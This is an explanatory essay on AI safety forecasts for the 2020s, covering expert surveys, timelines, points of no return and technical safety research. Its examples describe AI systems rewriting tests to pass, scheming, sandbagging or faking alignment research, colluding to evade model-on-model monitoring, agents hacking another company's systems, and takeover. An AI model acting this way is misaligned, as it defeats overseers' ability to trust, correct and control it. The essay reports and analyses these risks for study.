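# Will the 2020s go well for AI safety? US-China competition, company rivalry and democratic decline

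## What would it mean for the 2020s to go well?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, especially to a whole country or to humanity. People in the field disagree about whether the 2020s are more likely than not to end well. Pessimists point to three pressures. The United States and China compete over AI, and leaders in each country may fear that caution would let the other take the lead. AI companies compete for customers, staff and capital, which can set off a race to the bottom, in which each company does less safety work for fear that the others will get ahead. And an elected government could use AI to escape the limits that courts, legislatures and voters place on it. This would be an extreme form of democratic backsliding, in which those in office gradually weaken elections, courts, legislatures, the press or civil liberties.

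The argument is mostly about frontier AI, which covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Several of those companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a predicted date means little without the forecaster's definition. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all fields, although the US government has used the word for AI in general since September 2026.

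An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. A coding model that rewrites a test so that its broken program passes is misaligned in a small way. Loss of control, which is much worse, means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against them. Legal and scholarly definitions vary considerably, and some include milder episodes.

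### The state of AI in late 2026

The newest leading models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on 17 November according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long human programmers need for various software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete. The estimate was 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The later estimate is very uncertain because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's measurements have not caught up with the models since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment,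 Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as harder and harder to measure.

Those capabilities matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, with human researchers still directing the work. Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this attribution, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

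Models do worse on ordinary work than their benchmark results suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that models handle far shorter tasks in practice than benchmark trends imply. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, which is a reasonable explanation for the gap. It would also explain why the academic Ethan Mollick, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

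### Three standards of success

Someone who hopes that the 2020s go well could have any of these in mind:

- No catastrophe: AI causes no disaster before the end of 2029.
- No point of no return: at the end of 2029, people can still prevent a permanently bad outcome.
- Readiness: the decade ends with institutions and technical methods able to manage the AI that follows.

The no-catastrophe standard needs a threshold. The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a usable one in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), which describes catastrophic misuse as an event that would radically worsen the course of events for the United States or the world. Smaller harms don't meet this threshold, and some may even help as warning shots, which are harms or near-misses that people survive and that alarm them enough to change policy.

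The no-catastrophe standard is the easiest to check, but it can miss a great deal. Barak guesses that if the arrival of AGI turns out badly, no single disaster will be to blame. He expects a "hot mess" like the First World War, which no party intended as a four-year global conflict. In his example, the public blames AI for job losses and turns against it, construction of data centres slows, and computing power runs short. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, so that only the developers and the security services have the best systems. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes that it holds a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Nothing in the story breaches the no-catastrophe standard until that last step.

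The idea of a point of no return is meant to identify such cases earlier. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that the date to worry about is when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to do so, which may come years before any AI system holds power. In one of his examples, a developer has built a superhuman system but not yet released it. Nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who do not believe in the danger will soon build their own. In another, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared the situation to climate change, where the harm arrives long after the time for action.

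There may be no such date. Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future could be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. Applying the standard would then mean choosing a point in a gradual decline, and two people who agree on every fact could choose different years.

Beyond survival, readiness requires regulators, courts and legislatures that understand the systems and can act in time, and methods for testing and correcting models that still work as the models get stronger. The trend matters more here than where things stand at the end of the decade. Barak describes AI development as a continuous process in which each generation of systems helps build the next. He thinks the amount of misalignment is unlikely to stay exactly constant in such a process, so it will either shrink or grow. A world with many small failures but shrinking misalignment may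 be readier than one with few failures where nobody knows the trend.

A decade that meets the readiness standard has not passed a point of no return, because institutions that can manage whatever comes next can still prevent a permanently bad outcome. The probability of readiness therefore cannot be higher than the probability of avoiding the point of no return. Human extinction would fail every standard, but a decade could include a catastrophe that people survived and still meet the readiness standard, if the disaster frightened governments into building the necessary institutions.

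### One invented world, December 2029

Suppose that in December 2029, AI systems write nearly all the software at the leading companies and run most of the experiments used to develop their successors. Banks, hospitals, ministries and armies depend on them. AI has not caused a disaster. Each company tests its own models and chooses which results to publish, but the tests can no longer show whether a model behaves well in general or only when it detects a test. Regulators have small staffs and no legal power to stop a training run. Two bills to give them that power have failed because so much economic growth comes from the leading companies.

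This world passes the no-catastrophe standard. It fails on readiness, and an informed observer could see that at the time.

Whether this world has passed a point of no return depends on facts that nobody in it can observe at the end of the decade. The AI systems may do roughly what their developers intend, and a scare in 2031 may break the political deadlock while there is still time. In that case, the world was weakly governed and lucky. Or the systems may have picked up goals that nobody intended and be passing them on to their successors, in an economy that can no longer function without AI. In that case, the world passed the point of no return around 2028, with no event to mark it.

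In 2020, Kokotajlo described a similar situation, in which limited AI systems spread through the economy, capabilities improve much faster than alignment, and the money at stake creates too much opposition to slowing down. He considers that situation already lost. The invented world differs only in that the opposition might still give way. People's views on whether it could probably divide optimists from pessimists more than any fact about the models does.

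### What "better than even" commits a speaker to

"Better than even" odds of success could mean 51% or 95%. Someone who puts the probability of success at 70% still sees a 30% chance of failure, which is an enormous risk if failure includes humans permanently losing control over the future. So a person can consistently believe that things will probably turn out fine and that the danger justifies drastic action. Similarly, Barak calls himself an optimist who thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, and says he loses sleep over the bad ones.

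In a forecast of catastrophe, the deadline matters as much as the probability. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 can be nearly certain that 2029 will pass without catastrophe and still be pessimistic about the century. They are confident about 2029 because they expect dangerous systems to arrive later, which has little to do with how well anyone is preparing. The deadline for Barak's optimism is also loose, because he warns readers that the 2030 in his title could as well be 2035 or 2040.

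The same person can also give a different answer for each standard. Hypothetically, someone might assign a 90% chance to avoiding catastrophe, 70% to avoiding a point of no return, and 35% to readiness. Two people who agree on all three numbers could still disagree about whether the decade will go well if one is thinking of catastrophe and the other of readiness.

### "Have we already lost?"

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of blog posts from April 2026, is an unusually frank account of the pessimistic case by someone inside the field. Its author had helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, an early form of frontier safety policy, which is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. *Have we already lost?* concludes that the AI safety community had not passed the point of no return as of April 2026. That leaves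 open whether the point will pass before 2030 and whether anyone will be ready.

A reader objected that "outside our control" is a poor definition of losing, because other people may still be able to steer AI development if the AI safety community loses its influence. The objection is sound, since a legislature that has never heard of the AI safety community can still pass a law. It also applies to Kokotajlo's 2020 formulation.

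Part 1 of the series sets out the plan that the author and many colleagues were following in 2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through voluntary promises by companies to pause if their models showed dangerous capabilities.
2. Build AI strong enough to double or triple the productivity of researchers, and keep it in line with whatever methods work at that level, even if they would fail on stronger systems.
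3. Turn all that AI labour into technical and policy solutions for superintelligence.

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near term, and that humans could not solve alignment in time without AI's help. Another reader called it the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and pointed out that other groups had worked to preserve different plans. Those might still succeed if this one failed.

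Most of the reasons for doom in Part 2 of *Have we already lost?* concern the first step. The safety policies that other companies wrote after Anthropic's were mostly weaker, and many never mention withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since loosened its own. There is also less time to gain, since the author can no longer rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. METR's November finding about Anthropic has strengthened that worry. The US administration also opposes "AI safety" by name, has undone measures the author had welcomed, and has antagonised allies that an international agreement would need. One reader replied that contempt for the administration makes matters worse, because a national effort cannot succeed if half the voters think its advocates hate them.

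Against this, Part 3 of *Have we already lost?* gives several reasons to think it is still possible to gain time. Concrete dangers persuade people better than abstract ones, and the dangers have become concrete. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public for fear that people would use it to exploit weaknesses in software. The American public distrusts AI and large technology companies, though more because of electricity and jobs than extinction. Government safety institutes and company safety teams have mostly survived. Almost nobody in power wants to die. After their quarrels with Washington, European governments also seem more likely to act on their own if they become convinced of the danger. A sceptical reader asked what a European leader could do to slow an American company, then partly answered the question by noting that the chips come from Taiwan but the machines that make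 them come from the Netherlands. The obvious tool would be export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad.

The author's evidence on the second step is mixed. The ambitious research programmes of 2024 have not produced major results, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model functions from its internal parts. Cruder methods have lasted longer than some people expected. As of April 2026, models were bad at acting covertly, the written reasoning of OpenAI's models was still fairly honest, and no model had shown a coherent long-term goal of its own or tried to sabotage its developer. It is unclear how reassuring this is. A reader noted that Kokotajlo forecasts scheming only in stronger systems, so its absence in weaker ones is also consistent with the pessimistic view. AI agents also carried out several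 hacking incidents later that year.

Neither list includes much on the third step, which the author says got the least effort in 2024. This is a serious gap for anyone who cares about readiness, because readiness is roughly what the third step was meant to produce.

Anthropic appears among both the dangers in Part 2 and the hopes in Part 3. The danger is that the company now employs most of the field's skilled people, so its mistakes and commercial motives affect everyone. Part 2 also says that the AI safety community hardly exists independently of Anthropic, which one reader called an exaggeration, given how many other AI safety organisations there are. Another comment suggested a possible narrower reading, that organisations other than Anthropic and its close partners have little power to affect events. A reply called this narrower claim false for governance, policy and public opinion,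 but plausible for technical work. The hope comes from Anthropic's models having caught up with OpenAI's, because a careful company with a lead of six months to a year could use some of that time for safety. By November Anthropic was ahead on many benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But in the same month OpenAI claimed a higher score than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at a small fraction of the cost. The public models suggest that no company has a six-month lead.

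## What odds do forecasters give?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from below 0.1% to 70%. Part of that range is real disagreement, and the rest arises because forecasters answer different questions. Some estimate the chance of human extinction, and others the chance of any event that costs $100 billion. The time frames also differ, with some ending in 2030 and others having no deadline.

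### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. They answered the latest survey in December 2024, but the results did not come out until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five major conferences or in one major journal. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses.

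In the best-known question, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large numbers, with about a quarter of respondents at 25% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 survey the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The doubling of the median probably overstates how much more worried researchers became, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and a modest change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

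*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which the median probability of an "extremely bad" result such as extinction was 2%. That survey asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI, and respondents also gave probabilities for four milder outcomes, so the 2% and the 10% don't form a trend.

The AI Impacts question has no deadline, which makes it a poor guide to the 2020s. The same researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They therefore presumably expect most of the danger to come after 2030.

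Extinction is also not the main worry for most of them. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. These results are compatible with a median of 10%, because people can easily worry more about harms they already see every day than about a one-in-ten chance of something terrible.

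### Catastrophe by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks much more precise questions. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), and FRI also polls the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting near-future events. In May and June 2026 FRI asked about AI directly causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The answers, in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

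A second study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, uses a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three anonymous rounds, and showed them each other's reasoning between rounds.

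| Forecasters | What counts | Condition | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI kills over 10% of people | Slow progress | 2030 | 0.08% |
| Same | Same | Rapid progress | 2030 | 1% |
| Same | Same | Slow / rapid progress | 2100 | 2% / 10% |
| Same | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | None | 2050 | 62% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, mean of experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion, or civilisation-scale harm | No new safeguards | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

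The apparent contradiction between the two studies comes mostly from their different thresholds. Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people. A $100 billion loss is large but familiar in scale. People in the United States reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and FRI's experts see a one-in-four chance that the annual figure reaches $93 billion by 2031 if AI progresses rapidly.

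FRI's question about smaller disasters makes a better comparison. The median expert thinks that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives about 16%, which is close to the MIT figures, although medians from separate questions don't strictly multiply. The MIT study reports means, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, while FRI reports medians.

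*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists two pressures that pessimists emphasise, competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power, among the MIT panel's five sources of the most severe harm. In a scenario with practical, cost-effective safeguards, the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Those five included power centralisation but not competitive dynamics. They also included environmental harm and unemployment, so "catastrophe" here covers much more than AI escaping human control.

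FRI's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is now mainly of historical interest. According to FRI and Hadshar, it ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT, and had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts try to persuade each other. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity killed, and the median superforecaster gave 2%. These forecasts can't show what the participants would now say about this decade.

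### What named individuals say

The most prominent recent estimates come from people at the AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, a little over 3% would fall before the end of 2029. The risk by then is probably lower, because later systems will be more capable.

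The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the odds (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if governments don't regulate and companies don't slow down together (both in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Only Williams's figure would make disaster before 2030 more likely than not, and his conditions may not hold.

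Some informed people think the danger is tiny. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20%, and the sceptical group's as 0.12%. The worried participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters.

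### Scott Alexander's chain of estimates

A single probability doesn't show the steps that led to it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who also worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, published his steps separately in June 2026, in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He defines the point of no return as the moment when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI could be strong enough to eliminate them immediately, or it could run so much of the economy and government that people can't coordinate against it.

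Given how much companies now spend on safety, Alexander sees a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. His main reason for hope is that AI may be able to solve alignment before it can take over. Millions of copies of a system no smarter than the best human researchers could work on the problem for the equivalent of centuries. His main doubt is that alignment may be unusually hard to automate, because success is hard to measure and a misaligned system might do the research badly on purpose. He answers that such a system would still want its successors to share its goals, so it would have to do good alignment research in secret while faking the results it showed to humans, which is harder than doing poor work.

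If the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The AIs may be partly misaligned or loyal to a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered pandemic may come first. The combined chance of avoiding both kinds of failure is:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

That leaves 44% for a bad outcome and 56% for a good one. The calculation assumes that an AI that wants to eliminate humanity will succeed. This simplifies only slightly, because Alexander defines such an AI as one that nobody has a plausible chance of stopping. The 44% also depends on what counts as bad. Alexander thinks most AI-assisted coups would turn out tolerably, because a secure dictator in a world of plenty would have little reason to be cruel. A reader who considers any permanent dictatorship a disaster would put the chance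 of a bad outcome above 44%.

If companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, Alexander estimates that the 20% would become 50%. If the 30% stayed the same, the chance of a bad outcome would rise from 44% to 65%. By these estimates, a good outcome is more likely than not only if companies keep doing more for safety than the market rewards.

### How much of the 44% belongs to this decade?

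Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He expects a gap between AGI and the point of no return, with a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

The point of no return can arrive before 2030 only if AGI comes soon and the gap is short. A straight line between his figures for 2027 and 2034 gives about a 32% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. A generous assumption is that the gap then has a 25% chance of being short enough. If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, the chance of passing the point of no return this decade is about 8%. Taking 44% of that gives 3.5%.

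But fast AGI and a short gap would probably go together, since recursive self-improvement could cause both. In the extreme case, every world with a gap of less than three years also gets AGI very early. The chance of passing the point of no return before 2030 is then about 25%, and the chance of passing it by then with a bad outcome is about 11%. Haste could make those worlds worse than average. Alexander thinks that a good alignment team with years to work would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a rushed, mediocre one. Adding all 20 points to the 44% risk raises the 11% for this decade to 16%. His views probably imply a figure well below that, because his most likely scenario has AGI in 2031 and the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s. A pandemic or war on the way there could come earlier, but he gives no dates for those.

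Alexander can therefore support quite different answers to the question of whether the 2020s will go well:

- On the no-catastrophe standard, he gives no direct figure. FRI's experts put the chance of avoiding a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 99% or more, even with rapid progress.
- On the point-of-no-return standard, his numbers imply roughly an 84% to 96% chance that AI has not locked in a bad outcome by the end of 2029.
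- On the eventual outcome, with no deadline, the chance of success is 56%.

Kokotajlo's broader point of no return also covers worlds where the people who see the danger lose all influence before any AI could take over. Counting these worlds would lower the second figure, but Alexander's estimates don't show by how much.

None of these forecasters estimates readiness. The closest figure is from FRI, which found that experts see a 50% chance of the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricting the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. FRI didn't count this because the models had already been released. A government that can block one release may still be unable to judge the next, so even a confirmed case would be weak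 evidence of readiness.

Delay also counts for more in a forecast that ends in 2029 than in one with no end date. Alexander sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and only 15% if Washington opened talks today. He still puts the chance of extinction at about 20%, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, which doesn't lower the risk in a forecast with no end date. In a forecast that ends in 2029, postponing the danger past that year counts as much as preventing it. A pause that began in 2028 and achieved nothing by 2040 would still count as a success for the 2020s by every standard except readiness.

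### Fast and slow timelines

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, expects a much faster decade than Alexander does. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that human researchers can't keep up. Even at the time, most of its writers expected this to happen later than 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 and that others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s.

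The group's estimates have changed several times since. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. In a scenario from summer 2026, which AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act. By November the group had published an update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). According to the update's title, the intelligence explosion will apparently happen in 2027 "after all".

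The fast forecasts depend heavily on recursive self-improvement, and the evidence on whether it will happen is finely balanced. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could accelerate by itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to take over a growing share of research tasks and do the tasks it already performs with less and less computing power. Rapid gains in one can't make up for slow gains in the other. Tadepalli estimates that the share of tasks is probably growing fast enough, but that efficiency gains are so close to the required rate that they could fall on either side of it. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty in this result, so better data from AI companies could change the odds considerably.

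FRI's panel expects AGI much later. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. However, FRI's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, while Alexander's requires it to be capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A model with a few persistent weaknesses could meet his definition years before it met FRI's.

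People who see AI as a "normal technology" expect the slowest change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who popularised the phrase in 2025, argue that even very capable AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it, as factories did with electricity. If they are right, there will be time to notice problems and respond, and governments should concentrate on making society resilient to accidents and misuse.

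Alexander accepts much of the point about adoption. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread from the jobs where they were invaluable to most workplaces. His median estimate is ten years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He expects AI to spread faster than computers did because AI companies' revenue has grown faster and a capable AI could install itself and train the staff. He sees regulation as the strongest reason to expect delay, though he notes that it has held up Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

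The main disagreement is about whether slow adoption limits the danger. Alexander's median estimate is four years from AGI to AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields, compared with his ten years for adoption. So he expects laboratories to have superhuman systems while most offices are still adapting to earlier ones. Slow adoption would protect people from AI that needs control of the economy to do harm, but it would offer less protection against a system that could get what it needed by persuading its developers.

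### How far to trust the numbers

The people who answer are not a random sample, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which presents the 2023 AI Impacts survey, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the invitation. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method because they misunderstand it. The opposite bias is also likely. AI Impacts believes it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew on. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff, so including more company staff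 might well have raised the survey's estimates.

Other samples are much more skewed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, on a question adapted from AI Impacts. Irving's 50% comes from video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which says its sample is unrepresentative. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

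Expertise doesn't settle the matter either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers know little of the core ideas in AI safety, which may partly explain their low estimates. But people who already fear AI are also more likely to study those ideas, so the better-informed group may have started out more worried. In the latest AI Impacts survey, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. That seems right about the exact probability, but less so about whether the risk deserves attention, since about half the respondents gave at least 10%.

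The wording of a question affects forecasts at least as much as who answers it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 56-year difference suggests that many respondents don't have a settled forecast. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes the stronger complaint that asking about extinction promotes the idea. This may push some answers up, but it doesn't easily explain why so many people chose 10% or 25% when they could have written zero.

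Forecasts are also sometimes misreported. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times article gives the deadline for the 10% risk as "this decade", but Hubinger had said "within the next decade", so the summary moves his deadline from 2036 to 2029. FRI corrected one of its own reports, which had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. As a reader pointed out under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, respondents had estimated what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario matched reality best.

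Forecasters have a poor track record on AI capabilities, mostly because they expected too little progress. AI Impacts' date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years. In spring 2026, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The AI Futures Project's revisions show that forecasters who expect fast progress can also misjudge the pace.

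If FRI's experts underestimate how fast AI capabilities will advance, their rapid scenario deserves more weight, but this would have a limited effect on their forecast for 2030. Even if rapid progress were certain, the median expert's probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would be only 1%. A much higher probability would be justified only if the experts also underestimate how dangerous such AI would be, and no record of past forecasts can test that.

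A low estimate may also assume that people will respond to the danger. Some of FRI's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Because their estimates partly assume that governments will act well, using them to argue that governments needn't act would undermine that assumption.

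## Is technical safety work keeping up with AI capabilities?

The harm competition can do depends on how hard alignment is. A company in a hurry can still use good methods that are cheap and quick, but if they take years of careful work, any time lost to a race is dangerous. Scott Alexander leans towards the second view, since he sees much more risk if alignment work is rushed.

Two sets of results from August 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether safety work is keeping up. In a study that Anthropic published, AI agents reduced ten known kinds of misalignment with little human help. The same month, OpenAI and METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test in July.

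### Bounded misalignment

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, makes the optimistic argument that current models show "bounded misalignment". By this he means that when a model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task. The model may follow an instruction literally and miss its point, or it may finish the task by ignoring a limit any sensible user would have wanted. Barak doesn't see current models scheming, which means pretending to do one job while secretly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, a scheming model deliberately makes its successor even more misaligned.

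If Barak is right, developers can use models to monitor one another, with one model doing some work and a second, given different instructions, checking it. If both were schemers with the same goal, the second would cover for the first, and adding more checkers wouldn't help. Under bounded misalignment, a checker can still make mistakes, but it has no reason to help the first model hide anything. If three checkers each independently caught 70% of problems, only 2.7% would get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but if they all missed the same problems, 30% would get through. Barak adds that developers could use their strongest models as checkers, whereas someone who feared scheming would trust only weaker ones.

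One objection is that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. Barak answers that developers should monitor models throughout training, to catch scheming while models are still bad at it. He also notes how capable models have become without any sign of scheming. An OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even a summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long, so it could clearly carry out a long plan. But Barak doesn't define bounded misalignment precisely or try to prove that it is the main kind in current models. He also accepts that this may change, though he thinks careful monitoring would reveal it.

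### Automated alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a modest version of Alexander's hope that AI could solve alignment. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (finding an unintended way to score well).

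Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it where the other four could build on it. Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

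(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. To guard against false successes, they kept the test questions from the agents and didn't tell them about an additional benchmark. Another model read each method's code before it ran. They also rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

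The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents given only one benchmark to optimise did not find methods that generalised, so the success depended largely on people having already built several good tests for each failure.

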